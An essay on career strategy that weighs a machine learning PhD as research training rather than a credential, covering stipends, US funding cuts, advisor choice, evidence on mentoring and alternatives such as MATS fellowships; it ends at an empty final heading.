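# Treating a machine learning PhD as a paid research apprenticeship rather than a credential

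## What a machine learning PhD involves and what a student can get from it

A PhD is the highest degree that universities award for research. Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs that learn from data. A PhD student in machine learning spends several years on original research under an academic, called an advisor (or a supervisor in Britain), and then writes up the results. The degree is a common way into AI safety, the field that tries to stop AI systems from doing serious harm.

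Many people who give career advice in machine learning recommend the PhD for its research training and mentorship, and think the title matters little. They see the degree as, in effect, a paid research apprenticeship. The training value of a PhD is what a student learns during it and keeps whether or not they finish. Its credential value is what graduates gain because others recognise the completed degree, apart from anything they learned.

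### How the degree runs

In the US a PhD usually takes five to six years, with classes in the first two and research after that, according to 80,000 Hours' *Machine Learning PhDs*, an older guide from a careers nonprofit. A British PhD usually takes four years and consists of research from the start. British universities often want a master's degree first, though, as do many in the rest of Europe, and programmes without that requirement tend to run a year or two longer, so the real gap is smaller than it looks. Official US data fit the guide. The median computer science graduate of 2024 took 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme and was 30 at the end of it, as NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex* shows. (NCSES is the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering.)

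Students spend most of the working week programming, doing mathematics, reading papers and discussing ideas with collaborators. The PhD ends with a dissertation, which is either one long study or, more often in the US, a set of papers on related topics. A panel of academics decides whether it merits the degree.

The advisor is the student's main mentor. A good one helps pick the problem, comments on results and drafts, and later writes references. In the US, the advisor's grant often pays the student. Miller and Smith, in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*, call the whole American system an "apprenticeship model", in which students work alongside faculty while learning to become independent scientists. Some students see little of their advisor, however. 80,000 Hours' more recent guide, *AI safety technical research*, warns that a PhD means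 working alone for long periods with very little supervision or feedback.

A fourth-year machine learning student at Berkeley defended this loose structure in a comment on *how to phd*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The student wrote that it is hard to get fired from a PhD and that some advisors let people work on almost anything. In the student's view, this leaves three to five years to pursue whatever seems most important before a panel has to agree that the work merits a doctorate. The student acknowledged that plenty of people waste the time.

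Many US departments take PhD students straight from a bachelor's degree and award a master's along the way, once the student has passed enough courses and sometimes an exam or a short thesis. Students who quit after that point leave with the master's, which they call "mastering out". Of the people who earned computer science doctorates in 2024, 70.3% held a master's. NCSES reports that 52.6% had earned one at the university that later gave them the PhD, but this could be a share of all graduates or only of those with a master's. If the latter, the share of all graduates is about 37%. These figures cover only people who finished, so they don't measure how many leave with just a master's. British students often already hold a master's when they start and have less to gain from a second, although a university may award a research master's such as the MPhil to someone who doesn't finish the PhD.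 According to the older 80,000 Hours guide, students who leave early lose most of the PhD's value, but this is disputed.

### Who pays, and for what

A funded PhD student pays little or no tuition and receives a stipend to live on. In the US, students usually earn both by working as teaching assistants, who run classes and mark work for the department, or as research assistants, who work on a project for which someone, usually the advisor, has won funding. A smaller group holds fellowships, which generally come without duties.

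*Graduate Support*, part of the Computing Research Association's annual survey of North American departments, reports that universities funded 99% of the teaching assistants in US departments in 2025 but only 40% of the research assistants. Outside grants paid for the rest. The terms in DePaul University's *PhD Funding* are typical. The university covers tuition for two courses a quarter and pays $31,050 a year in exchange for 20 hours of work a week as a research assistant.

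This arrangement doesn't always fit the idea of an apprenticeship. The 20 hours are themselves training if the grant matches the student's own interests, but if it doesn't, or if the hours go on marking, the student is partly exchanging other work for training.

In 2025–26 the median nine-month stipend in US computer science departments was about $26,500 for a teaching assistant, $27,400 for a research assistant and $34,000 for a fellow. Students may earn more over the summer. Private departments paid assistants a median of roughly $38,000 to $40,000, compared with $25,000 to $26,000 at public ones, and a tenth of departments paid research assistants less than $14,000. Emory University's *2025 – 2026 PhD Stipend Rates* lists $40,324 for the full year for computer science students, and Columbia University's *PhD Students* gives a minimum of $50,008 in 2026–27 for those on fellowships without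 duties.

In Britain, the benchmark for PhD stipends is the minimum that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency, sets for its own students. UKRI's *Guidance for training grant holders* lists a tax-free stipend of £20,780 for 2025–26, plus £5,006 towards fees, and a stipend of £21,805 for 2026–27. UKRI supports only about one in five doctoral students, according to Dementia Researcher, but its minimum influences what other funders pay (UKRI, 2025). Students from abroad need to check who covers their higher fees. University of Warwick's *PGR Stipend & Fee Rates* lists £25,290 to £33,110 for overseas students in 2026–27, against £5,238 for British ones. In several continental European countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, many PhD students are salaried university employees.

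PhD stipends are far below what the same people could earn elsewhere. 80,000 Hours gives the median pay of a software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2020 as $222,000. "Paid" means that a student can get by without taking on debt, at least in the better-funded departments.

### What the US funding cuts have done

PhD places in the United States have become scarcer since 2025. Miller and Smith write that federal agencies have cancelled existing grants and slowed down new ones, even though Congress had appropriated adequate money. According to Scientific American, the administration has also twice proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of basic research, by more than half. Admitting a PhD student commits a university to five or six years of support, which is hard to promise when grants may disappear. Some universities now let departments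 admit students only when the money is already in hand.

The number of new doctoral students in computing fell by 12.8% between 2024 and 2025, from 3,419 to 2,982, at the 119 departments that reported both years in CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. Across the sciences as a whole, the number fell by 10%, according to MATR's *As Universities Cut Back Research New Ph.D. Enrollment in the Sciences Dropped* (2026). For autumn 2026, 55 major research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students across all subjects than the year before. Yet between 2022 and 2025, applications from Americans rose by 44% and those from abroad by 88% at the 63 departments that CRA's *Doctoral Programs* tracks over time.

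The counts seem solid, but the explanation deserves a little more caution because Miller and Smith work for the Association of American Universities, whose members are partly funded by federal grants. MATR attributes most of the 2025 decline to lower international enrolment, and immigration policy probably contributed to that, as Miller and Smith acknowledge.

Some current students have also lost their funding midway and had to abandon their thesis work or find a new advisor, and some will finish more than a year late. The risk is greatest for a research assistant whose pay depends on a single grant. A fellowship offers some protection and can let a student work with an advisor who has little money, but the number awarded varies widely from year to year. NSF cut its graduate fellowships, which provide three years of support, to 1,000 in 2025, partly reversed the cut, and then awarded a record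 2,599 in 2026. Zhang (2026), in *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year*, reports that the agency plans about 1,500 for 2027.

### Research leads and research contributors

The value of the training depends on the job the student wants, and advice on AI safety careers usually distinguishes two. A research lead generates and filters research ideas, sets the direction of a project and decides how to respond to its results, often while managing a team. A research contributor mainly carries out research that others have proposed, and in machine learning is often an engineer. Leads need less programming skill and more research taste, the ability to judge which questions and ideas are worth pursuing before the results are in. Contributors need to be very good at building things. 80,000 Hours reports that Google DeepMind's safety team was willing to interview engineers who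 could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, which gives a rough test of that skill.

A machine learning PhD mainly prepares students to lead research. 80,000 Hours thinks its chief benefit is probably practice in setting and pursuing their own research agenda. It calls the degree "practically the default" for aspiring research leads, and the vast majority of leads have one. People who want to be research contributors often do better to work as engineers from the start. Some contributors do become leads without a PhD, though, and the distinction between the two roles is increasingly blurred at some large labs.

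### Six things a PhD can provide

The benefits of a PhD can be divided more finely than into training and a credential. *how to phd*, a post by an MIT graduate student who works on catastrophic risks from biology, lists six benefits and asks prospective students which they would trade for which others. It applies this division to two invented people, Kevin and Anita, using admittedly made-up weights.

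| Good | What it means | Kevin | Anita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | A technical skill or body of knowledge that is hard to learn elsewhere | – | 70%, together with network |
| Process | Learning to do research in general, from a new idea to a finished project | – | – |
| Network | Other researchers to rely on, hire or work with later | – | (counted under skill) |
| Credential | The letters after the name, a famous university, well-known awards | 30% | – |
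| Publication | Papers that impress other technical people | – | 30% |
| Urgency | Having an impact sooner rather than later | 70% | – |

Kevin has a degree in bioengineering and a year's experience at a young organisation, where he did a mixture of research and operations. He would like to run a biosecurity organisation or, failing that, advance in a policy career. People he trusts think he could do either job already, but they warn him that policymakers may not take him seriously with only a bachelor's degree. So he wants the credential as soon as possible. The skills he learns hardly matter, and nobody he needs to persuade will read his papers. Given these priorities, the post's advice is to find the shortest programme with a recognised name and the lightest requirements, meet the publication requirement quickly, put almost no effort into classes and spend the time saved on useful projects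 outside the degree. Alternatively, he could choose a slower programme under an advisor who will let him do the work he wanted to do anyway.

Different weights can reverse the ranking of two offers. Suppose Kevin has two, scored out of ten (these scores are also invented). A famous university, where he would finish quickly under an advisor who is rarely around, scores 8 for urgency, 8 for credential, and 3 each for skill and process. An obscure department, where he would spend six years with a superb mentor, scores 3 for urgency, 4 for credential, and 9 each for skill and process. With Kevin's weights, the famous university gets 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 8 = 8.0 and the obscure department gets 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3. For a student who cares only about skill and process, in equal parts, the same offers score 3 and 9.

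That second student fully holds the apprenticeship view. Skill and process come first because a mentor can pass them on, and the credential comes last. The post advises this student to look for a mentor and a group of peers with a record of solid work, and not to give them up for a more prestigious university. For someone who wants process but also feels the urgency, it suggests choosing the programme for its research mentor and committing in advance to drop out if a compelling opportunity appears. These are almost exactly the apprenticeship view's two recommendations, although the post would advise Kevin to do the opposite.

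Anita's case suggests that researchers should not all want the same thing. She hopes to become a professor, but she has already led a project from conception to a paper in *Nature*, so she needs to learn laboratory technique much more than how to run a project.

Much of the disagreement over the title is therefore about whom the advice is for. Someone who wants to be a professor needs the degree whatever they learn along the way, and Kevin needs it for his audience. Most computing PhD graduates take jobs outside academia. Of the new US PhDs of 2025 whose jobs CRA could trace, 62% went into industry, 32% into academia and 3% into government. People differ just as much in how much weight they give to urgency, which in machine learning depends heavily on AI timelines, meaning estimates of how soon AI will transform society or take over research work. At the median pace, a student who starts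 in autumn 2027 will finish in 2033. To someone with short timelines, those years seem like most of the time that matters, although 80,000 Hours replies that research done during a PhD can be useful in itself and that a student who learns that time is short can quit.

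## The case that the training is what matters

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how AI models work internally, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025 that students should view a PhD as "an environment to learn and gain skills" and are wrong to assume that they have to finish it. Nanda has only an undergraduate degree and joked that the most important reason for his early success was that he hadn't wasted five years on a PhD. But he thinks mentorship is one of the most useful ways into research, and that a PhD often suits people who want to create new research agendas, because nobody can really stop PhD students from working on what they like.

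In its guide to AI safety research, 80,000 Hours similarly advises readers to compare the mentors on offer, because a job in industry could teach them much more or much less than a particular PhD. If the purpose of a PhD is training, it is worth doing when it trains the student better than the next best option.

### How a mentor speeds up learning

Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher who enjoyed his own PhD, explains in some detail why the training should work. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, he argues that a PhD is usually the best preparation for becoming a research lead, though not for most other roles.

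Research taste is hard to learn because the feedback is slow. Nanda compares a junior researcher to a neural network in training, which needs plenty of good data. A programmer finds out within minutes or hours whether their code works, but a researcher needs days or weeks to find out whether an experiment was good, and months to find out whether the project was a good idea.

Gleave's solution is to learn from a mentor's judgement. Testing an idea could take a student six months, but an experienced mentor should have an immediate sense of how promising it is. A student who brings a new idea to each weekly meeting gets the mentor's assessment of it right away. The mentor also explains the reasoning, and the student tries to predict what the mentor will say next time. Gleave advises doing the same with other professors, senior students and postdocs (researchers a few years past their PhDs).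 Eventually the student's judgement starts to differ from the advisor's, which Gleave takes as a sign that the student is becoming a research lead.

Over five years, a student who tests one idea at a time finishes about 10 experiments. In that time, the student gets 250 judgements from weekly meetings, assuming 50 working weeks a year.

But a mentor's judgement is a prediction that can be wrong, so its value depends on how often the mentor is right. Suppose that half of all ideas are good and that each experiment settles whether one idea is good. Ten experiments then provide ten bits of information. A mentor who is right 70% of the time provides about 0.12 bits per judgement, or about 30 bits over 250 judgements. If the mentor is right only 60% of the time, the total falls to about 7 bits, which is less than the experiments provide. The two totals are equal when the mentor is right about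 62% of the time.

Even this overestimates mentors, because it assumes their mistakes are independent. A mentor with a blind spot will make the same mistake every week, and the student will probably learn it. That is a good reason to follow Gleave's advice to learn from several researchers.

Few students will get 250 judgements on their own ideas. Gleave suggests working on other people's ideas for the first year or two, and some students rarely see their advisor. He thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, or about 125 meetings over five years. Comments on a Google Doc every three months, which he considers inadequate, would come to 20 rounds of feedback.

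Gleave also thinks PhDs give people the right incentives. Universities judge advisors partly by how well their students do, so advisors want those students to publish and find good jobs. Students have to write for conferences and defend their work, which teaches them to persuade researchers outside their own circle. Several years of funding also gives them time to try two or more risky agendas. But he thinks that although PhDs teach students to predict whether a project will work, they do very little to teach the important skill of judging whether the result would matter for safety. Students have to learn that elsewhere, for instance at AI safety workshops or through an internship.

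### The objection that other places train people better

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone who quit a German PhD in AI safety, argues against the degree partly because students get feedback too slowly. Projects run for months or years, and students find out whether one worked only when reviewers accept the paper or somebody uses the method. They may meet their advisor once a week, and the advisor may not be an expert on their topic. Companies and nonprofits typically offer more check-ins and a team to learn from.

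However, one meeting a week is enough for Gleave's argument. The disagreement is mostly about whether the advisor knows the topic well enough to judge the student's ideas, which varies by advisor.

The post also criticizes what students learn to work on. Researchers inside a company hear immediately which safety problems have come up and what evidence would convince the people in charge. Academics often have to guess, and may first consider whether a project would make a publishable paper. This is close to Gleave's own worry that students don't learn which results matter.

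Academics also have less computing power and often can't look inside the most advanced models. In a reply to a reader, the former student called the shortage of computing power a medium-sized problem. Academics can often show that an idea works on a small model, and some fields, such as interpretability (the study of how models work internally), need less computing power. But the former student regularly dropped ideas for lack of it, and students can't learn much from ideas they never test.

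The post admits that these are one person's impressions, mainly of one German programme. It also accepts the most important part of the case for a PhD, which is that students slowly get better at judging ideas by having them, seeing them fail and having more. They wouldn't develop that skill if a boss told them what to work on.

One commenter on Gleave's post objected more harshly that many PhDs teach bad methods of research and inference, sometimes give students an incentive to commit fraud, and train them to write to sound smart rather than to explain things clearly. The commenter argued that almost any other job would be better preparation for a research career unless the advisor does clear, honest and high-quality research.

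Gleave agreed that students should avoid such labs at all costs, but he rejected the conclusion. Whoever their advisor is, PhD students learn to compare a new method with a baseline (usually a simpler or existing method), repeat each run with different random starting points, and report confidence intervals, which indicate how much a result might vary by chance. Gleave finds these simple habits remarkably often missing from AI safety research by people who have neither done a PhD nor had close mentoring. He added that students also learn from classes, lab mates, postdocs and peer reviewers, and that most of the people he has seen work under flawed advisors turned out to be fine researchers. He admitted that this could be a selection effect, since universities may have picked people who would have done well anyway.

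The point about other sources of mentorship seems stronger than the one about habits. Learning to use baselines and confidence intervals is valuable, but it doesn't take five years.

Another commenter, who had a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, estimated that students usually spend less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programmes. But a small share of the time could provide much of the benefit if Gleave is right about how people learn research taste and the student gets that time every week or two. An hour with a mentor, for example, is only 2.5% of a 40-hour week.

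### Companies, independent research and fellowships

The main alternatives to a PhD are a research job, independent research and a fellowship, which is a paid, mentored research placement that lasts months. The fellowship figures below come from MATS, a nonprofit that places fellows with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere.

| Route | Mentor time | Freedom | Length | Pay |
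|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD | Often one meeting a week, sometimes much less | High, unless a grant fixes the topic | 5.7 years (US median) | About $27,400 for nine months (US median for research assistants) |
| Company research job | Regular contact with a manager and colleagues | Usually lower, but varies by team | Open-ended | Usually far more than a PhD stipend |
| Independent research | None by default | Complete | Up to the researcher | None guaranteed |
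| MATS fellowship | At least an hour a week | Shared with the mentor, who may set the direction | 10 to 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months | $6,400 a month in winter 2027, plus housing, meals and travel |

Nanda and Gleave both acknowledge that companies are better at teaching engineering. But Gleave objects that managers often set the agenda, so research contributors get little practice at choosing what to work on. He thinks safety nonprofits have a similar problem, and that their staff are often too junior to mentor well. He recommends such jobs for the first year or two of a future research lead's career.

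Some of his commenters thought this understated what industry offers. One guessed that five years as a research engineer teaches research skills at least as well as most PhDs. An OpenAI employee with no undergraduate degree described getting mentorship from a manager, advice from many colleagues and substantial time to explore their own research directions, but warned that the case was unusual. Nanda thinks that differences between teams typically matter more than the difference between academia and industry. He has an interest here because he hires researchers for a company, but Gleave similarly thinks that a machine learning engineer at a top AI safety nonprofit is probably better off than a PhD student in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety.

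Many applicants can't choose between a PhD and a research job, because jobs at the leading companies and safety organisations are hard to get. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* concedes that middling and good PhD programmes are often easier to get into, and it regards a PhD as a reasonable alternative for someone who has tried and failed to get a research job.

Independent research looks like the weakest option for training. It offers complete freedom and no pressure to publish, but the researcher usually works alone and has to find a mentor. Gleave thinks this may be only a modest disadvantage in fields where experiments produce results quickly, such as interpretability. In other fields, a beginner can spend months on an idea that an experienced researcher would have quickly dismissed.

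Fellowships are the most serious rival, because they offer the kind of mentoring that Gleave recommends. In its *Summer 2025* terms, MATS promised at least an hour a week with a mentor, plus help from research managers who track progress and sort out problems. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* listings, fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, commonly got two or three hours. Nanda gives each pair of his MATS fellows an hour and a half a week. He chooses people who can work fairly independently, leaves the coding to them and concentrates on priorities and research taste, where a little of his time helps a lot.

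MATS also pays better. It offers $6,400 a month for winter 2027, more than double the roughly $3,000 a month that the median research assistant earns during the academic year, and provides free housing and meals. Fellows on technical tracks also get up to $16,000 a month for computing, which addresses one of the main complaints about academia.

Research programmes differ in how much freedom they give participants. In a summer 2026 listing, one mentor told applicants to expect an assigned project direction and freedom to decide the tactics. Under MATS's Winter 2026 terms, fellows and mentors develop directions together, and fellows gain independence as the programme goes on. At GovAI, which runs three-month fellowships in AI governance, fellows on the research track choose their own project.

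The main weakness of fellowships is that they are short. A 12-week fellowship with an hour of mentoring a week provides 12 hours, and a full year's extension at the same rate would bring the total to about 64. A PhD student who sees an advisor for an hour a week gets about 250 hours in five years. One commenter on Gleave's post thought that developing good research taste probably takes years of mentoring, which a fellowship can't provide.

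MATS has been moving in that direction, however. About 75% of fellows have historically stayed on for another 6 to 12 months, according to MATS (2025). MATS has also launched a Residency, which will support researchers for 6 to 24 months while they pursue their own ambitious agendas. The Residency has no track record yet, as the first residents should start in early 2027.

MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but people who pass its screening might well have found safety jobs anyway. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the summer 2026 programme, an acceptance rate of about 5%. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a test of research taste that many of them also took as part of the selection process. In the summer of 2023, 13% of fellows already held a PhD and another 10% were working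 on one, so the fellowship partly supplements the degree.

Alumni of the MATS fellowship credit it with more than training. MATS surveyed former fellows in late 2025 and received 123 responses, mostly from people who were engaged or successful. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 named greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A fellowship evidently has some credential value of its own, so its job outcomes are not a good measure of how well it trains people.

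### What AI does to the value of research training

AI systems now do much of the programming and other execution that used to fill a PhD student's week, which weakens one part of Gleave's argument. If AI cuts the time to test an idea from six months to two weeks, a student can finish about 125 experiments in five years instead of 10. A weekly mentor then gives only two judgements for each experimental result, and the results are more reliable than the judgements. Students should be able to learn more on their own, at least in fields where the delay doesn't come from limited computing power or from running the experiments.

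The same change probably makes research taste more valuable. When experiments are easy to run, the hard part is choosing them and interpreting the results. A PhD therefore looks better than it did a few years ago if it gives the student practice at choosing problems, and worse if the student mostly carries out an advisor's plans.

AI can also supply some of the feedback. Nanda recommends asking several models to criticise a piece of work, with instructions that discourage flattery. A student could get a verdict on a research idea every day this way, but the verdicts are useful only if the models are right often enough, and a student who relies on one model will pick up its blind spots. Nanda also advises people who are learning to code to write the code themselves and use AI only as a tutor, because otherwise they won't understand it. The same is probably true of research, where a student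 who lets AI choose the experiments may learn less even if they publish more.

Jad Tarifi, a former AI leader at Google, is much more pessimistic. He thinks young people who pursue a PhD will be throwing away years of their lives because AI is advancing so fast (Fore, 2026, *Ex–Google exec says degrees in law and medicine are a waste of time*). His argument is most convincing for technical skills that AI can already replace. For research taste, its strength depends on whether AI becomes better than people at choosing research questions before the student has had much chance to use the training.

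Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead takes around five years. He therefore considers the path unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within five years, but much stronger on a ten-year timeline. One commenter objected that AI arriving "within ten years" is different from AI arriving in ten years, since it could come next year. Another replied that a PhD could still be worthwhile if it made someone's research three times better but left them half as long to do it.

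The two commenters are right in different cases. If transformative AI arrives in exactly ten years, someone who skips the PhD gets ten years of work, while someone who does it gets five years at triple value, equivalent to 15. But if AI is equally likely to arrive at the end of any of the next ten years, the person who skips the PhD gets 5.5 years of work on average. The person who does it averages only 1.5 years after graduating, equivalent to 4.5, so the PhD is the worse choice.

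That comparison counts the work done during the PhD as worthless, which 80,000 Hours disputes. On average, the student spends four years on the PhD before either finishing it or being overtaken by AI. If the work done in that time is worth at least a quarter of what the student would have done elsewhere, the PhD does at least as well. The tripling is only a guess, and the comparison assumes that people who skip the PhD don't improve on the job, which favors the PhD. Still, a student who can work on AI safety from the start has a much better case for a PhD than one who must spend those years on an unrelated grant.

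## Choosing an advisor and deciding whether to leave

A student who wants training should choose the advisor who will train them best, and that is often not the best-known researcher who makes an offer. In the podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that managing people is a very different skill from doing research. He thinks the most famous advisors are often the worst, because some are too busy for their students and others lack the patience or have little interest in helping people develop.

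In its 2017 guide, 80,000 Hours ranked the research group's prestige first, saying the group should regularly get papers into the top machine learning conferences. It ranked second having an advisor who supports students, works well with them and shares their interests. It recommended looking for a famous advisor only after meeting both criteria. Famous researchers often have better funding and connections, but many are too busy to comment on students' work, so a junior professor can be the better choice. Some universities let students have both a famous advisor and a junior one.

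A group can publish well under a busy professor if someone else trains the students. Lewis Hammond, one of four PhD students on a panel that AI Safety Support held in 2021, said that postdocs and other senior people do most of the supervising in some labs. Applicants should find out who would train them and talk to that person too.

### What to ask before accepting

80,000 Hours now says it can be very hard to tell in advance whether an advisor is a good choice, and suggests asking current and former students frank questions. Former students can probably speak more freely because they depend less on the advisor. Pablo Moreno, another of the panellists, would ask how happy students are and how much freedom they have.

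Applicants can ask an advisor's current students how many hours they spent with the advisor last month, how long comments on a draft take, when they last worked on an idea of their own, and what happened to the people who left. Specific questions like these are harder to answer with something merely polite. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* also suggests asking the advisor whether they already have a plan for the student, since a grant may fix the topic.

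The lab's publications are another check, because the first author of a machine learning paper usually led the work. If junior students rarely appear first, they are probably spending their early years on other people's projects. That may suit a beginner, but it should change later.

Applicants should also ask whether the lab has guaranteed funding and whether the advisor plans to move. 80,000 Hours warned in 2017 that losing an advisor can be "catastrophic", because the university may have nobody else with the right expertise.

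People who care about AI safety also have to choose between a good advisor and one who works on safety. Stephen Casper, also on the panel, thought applicants give too much weight to the topic. Many academics do relevant work without calling it safety, and a student can collaborate with others in the lab or do some safety research on the side. This is good advice for learning to do research, but harder to follow for someone who expects AI to transform society before they graduate.

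### Evidence on how much advisors matter

Students of successful advisors tend to do well, but successful advisors also choose from the best applicants. To measure the value of the mentoring, researchers need to separate its effect from the effect of selection.

The best evidence comes from Nazi Germany, where the government dismissed 18% of mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934, mostly because they were Jewish. Göttingen lost almost 60% of its mathematicians, while many departments lost none. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) uses data on 690 people who earned mathematics PhDs between 1923 and 1938 to compare how students' results changed in departments that lost professors and in departments that didn't. Because the dismissals had nothing to do with how good the students were, the comparison largely removes the effect of good students choosing good departments.

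Waldinger measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors' work. An increase of one standard deviation in quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, compared with an average of 24%. It raised the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points, compared with an average of 19%.

These effects are large, but they are for whole departments, so they don't show how much difference one advisor makes. They are also effects of professors' skill at research, not at mentoring. They suggest that students benefit from training among strong researchers, even if Nanda is right that many strong researchers are poor mentors.

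*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) compared individual mentors, using data on 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, but not computer science. It grouped mentors with almost identical records, including their citations, number of students and university rank. Each group had one mentor who later won a scientific prize. After further adjustments, students who graduated before their mentor won the prize, and so couldn't have chosen the mentor because of it, were 2.1 times as likely to win a prize themselves as students of the matched mentors.

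The two groups of students got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, which suggests they started out equally promising. For about ten years after graduating, the future prizewinners' students had fewer citations, averaging 28 a year against the other group's 37, but they later pulled ahead. If this reflects the mentoring, a student's early publications are a poor guide to how good the mentoring was.

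However, matching can only account for what appears in a mentor's record. Perceptive students may have recognised the better scientist before the prize committees did, and prizewinning mentors are well placed to nominate their former students for other prizes.

Ma and colleagues also found that students did worse when their mentor had more students, and better when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote few papers with them. This fits the advice to look for an advisor who has time for students and gives them freedom, although the independent students may have done better because they were more talented.

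In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs (2025) tested for selection more directly, using data on about 8,000 economics PhDs from eight elite American universities. When they compared individual students, the best predictor of success was how much the advisors' previous students had published. If those students had averaged one more paper each, the new student published about 25% more. The advisors' own publications also predicted success.

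They then asked whether a university's graduates did better overall when it employed more of these advisors. The university's overall results should rise if the advisors improve their students, but stay the same if they only attract students who would have done best anyway. The evidence for an effect was much weaker in this comparison, and it held up best for advisors' own research output. An advisor's list of successful former students may therefore mostly reflect whom the advisor recruits.

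Angrist and Diederichs found no sign that students suffered when their advisors had many other students, which conflicts with Ma and colleagues' findings. This may be because economics students often have several advisors, so a busy one matters less.

Such a list can also mislead because it leaves people out. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022) reports that students from large groups who stay in academia do better than those from small groups, but that a smaller share of them stay. Applicants should ask about everyone who joined the lab, including those who quit.

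The evidence on computer science does less to rule out selection. *Understanding the Advisor-advisee Relationship via Scholarly Data Analysis* (2020) links advisors of high academic standing to more successful students, but selection would also produce this pattern.

*Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (Hong, Liu and Ni, 2026) gives figures for mathematics and computing from a much larger dataset of 250,838 advisor–student pairs at American universities. Students of early-career advisors had about 16% higher odds of getting a faculty job within five years than students of late-career advisors. The gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for what the students published during the PhD. Students of late-career advisors had 24% higher odds of later working with one of their advisor's collaborators without the advisor.

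Junior professors seem to help students more with producing papers, while senior professors seem to offer more contacts. These are only associations, and faculty jobs matter less in computing, where most new PhDs go into industry. Still, these findings give applicants little reason to reject a junior professor who has time for them.

### Leaving for a better job

80,000 Hours warned in 2017 that people who drop out "lose most of the value of the PhD", but it says in its current guide that students can drop out relatively easily if they learn that AI is arriving sooner than expected.

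Both could be true, because leaving can be easy and still have serious drawbacks. But the 2017 claim holds only if most of a PhD's value is in the credential rather than the training, and even that guide mentions two people who dropped out and quickly found valuable jobs in machine learning engineering.

A student offered a better job should compare it with what the remaining years of the PhD would add. Suppose that each year of training is worth 10 points and the finished degree is worth another 20. At the start, a six-year PhD is worth 80 points, or about 13 a year. With one year left, finishing is worth 30 points. A job worth 20 points a year is therefore worth leaving for at the start but not in the final year. If the finished degree is worth nothing, every year of the PhD is worth 10 points and the student should take the job at any stage.

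Nanda sees leaving for a serious research job as a success. If a student expects to do better there than in the PhD, he says, "that's kind of the point of doing a PhD." He adds that taking a year's leave of absence is often quite easy, which lets a student try the job before giving up their place in the program.

Nanda's example is Josh Engels, whom he persuaded to leave an interpretability PhD a few years early and join the team at Google DeepMind. Nanda admits he is very biased about whether this was the right decision. He had already seen excellent research from Engels, so he didn't need a degree as evidence of Engels's ability. Most students who leave won't have such a strong record or an employer who knows their work so well. The case also supports starting a PhD, since Engels was a student when he did the research that impressed Nanda.

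### Leaving because the training is poor

A student with a bad advisor often has no job offer to compare with the PhD, but they can try to improve their training before deciding to leave. Some can change advisor. This is easiest early on and in a department where several people work on related topics, and much harder for a student whose pay comes from one professor's grant. According to a commenter on *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post for junior AI safety researchers, many computer science programmes ask students to choose an advisor only after admission. This lets students see how potential advisors work before choosing one.

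Adding a second advisor may be easier than replacing the first. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck's *A genealogical approach to academic success* (2020) found that, among more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields, those who had several advisors later supervised more PhD students themselves. The number of students supervised is a narrow measure of success, but the finding suggests that sharing a student does no great harm. Students can also visit another lab or work from an AI safety hub in Berkeley, Boston or London.

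A mediocre PhD advisor doesn't determine a researcher's future. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained both as PhD students and as postdocs, and found that their postdoc mentors mattered more to their success than their PhD advisors did.

If none of this works, the student should consider leaving, even without a job lined up. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* recounts how its author planned, before starting the PhD, to reassess it later and leave if it was no longer right. By then, the author was unhappy and unproductive and no longer believed the work would have any impact. The plan made it easier to quit, and the author says quitting turned out great.

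One happy outcome doesn't show that most unhappy students should quit. But students may stay because they would feel like failures or let other people down if they left, and the planned review addresses that problem. It works best if the student writes down in advance what would count as poor training, such as going months without useful feedback.

A reader of the post objected that people who want to do research should do a PhD if they can get one, because it is the easiest research funding to get without already having the degree. Students can also do fellowships and attend training events while enrolled. This is a good reason to compare a disappointing PhD with the available alternatives rather than with an ideal job.

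Advisors also affect who finishes. Van Ours and Ridder, whose work Waldinger cites, studied economics students at three Dutch universities and found that those whose advisors were more active in research were less likely to drop out and more likely to finish. Some of this could be selection too. But a high dropout rate in one lab deserves an explanation, especially if other labs in the department do better.

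Poor mental health is another common reason to leave. 80,000 Hours attributes much of the strain to isolation and the difficulty of adjusting to independent work. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* adds the frustration of seeing reviewers reject papers for bad reasons. To find out how much of the distress the PhD causes, researchers have to follow the same people from before they start, since people who choose a PhD may differ from those who don't.

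Gleave thinks many of these problems come from learning to lead research, wherever people do it. His impression is that independent researchers and staff at some AI safety nonprofits may fare as badly as PhD students, while people in more structured jobs often do better. If he is right, a student struggling with isolation should look for a job with a team and a good manager, since leaving to do independent research could make things worse.

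### What leaving costs

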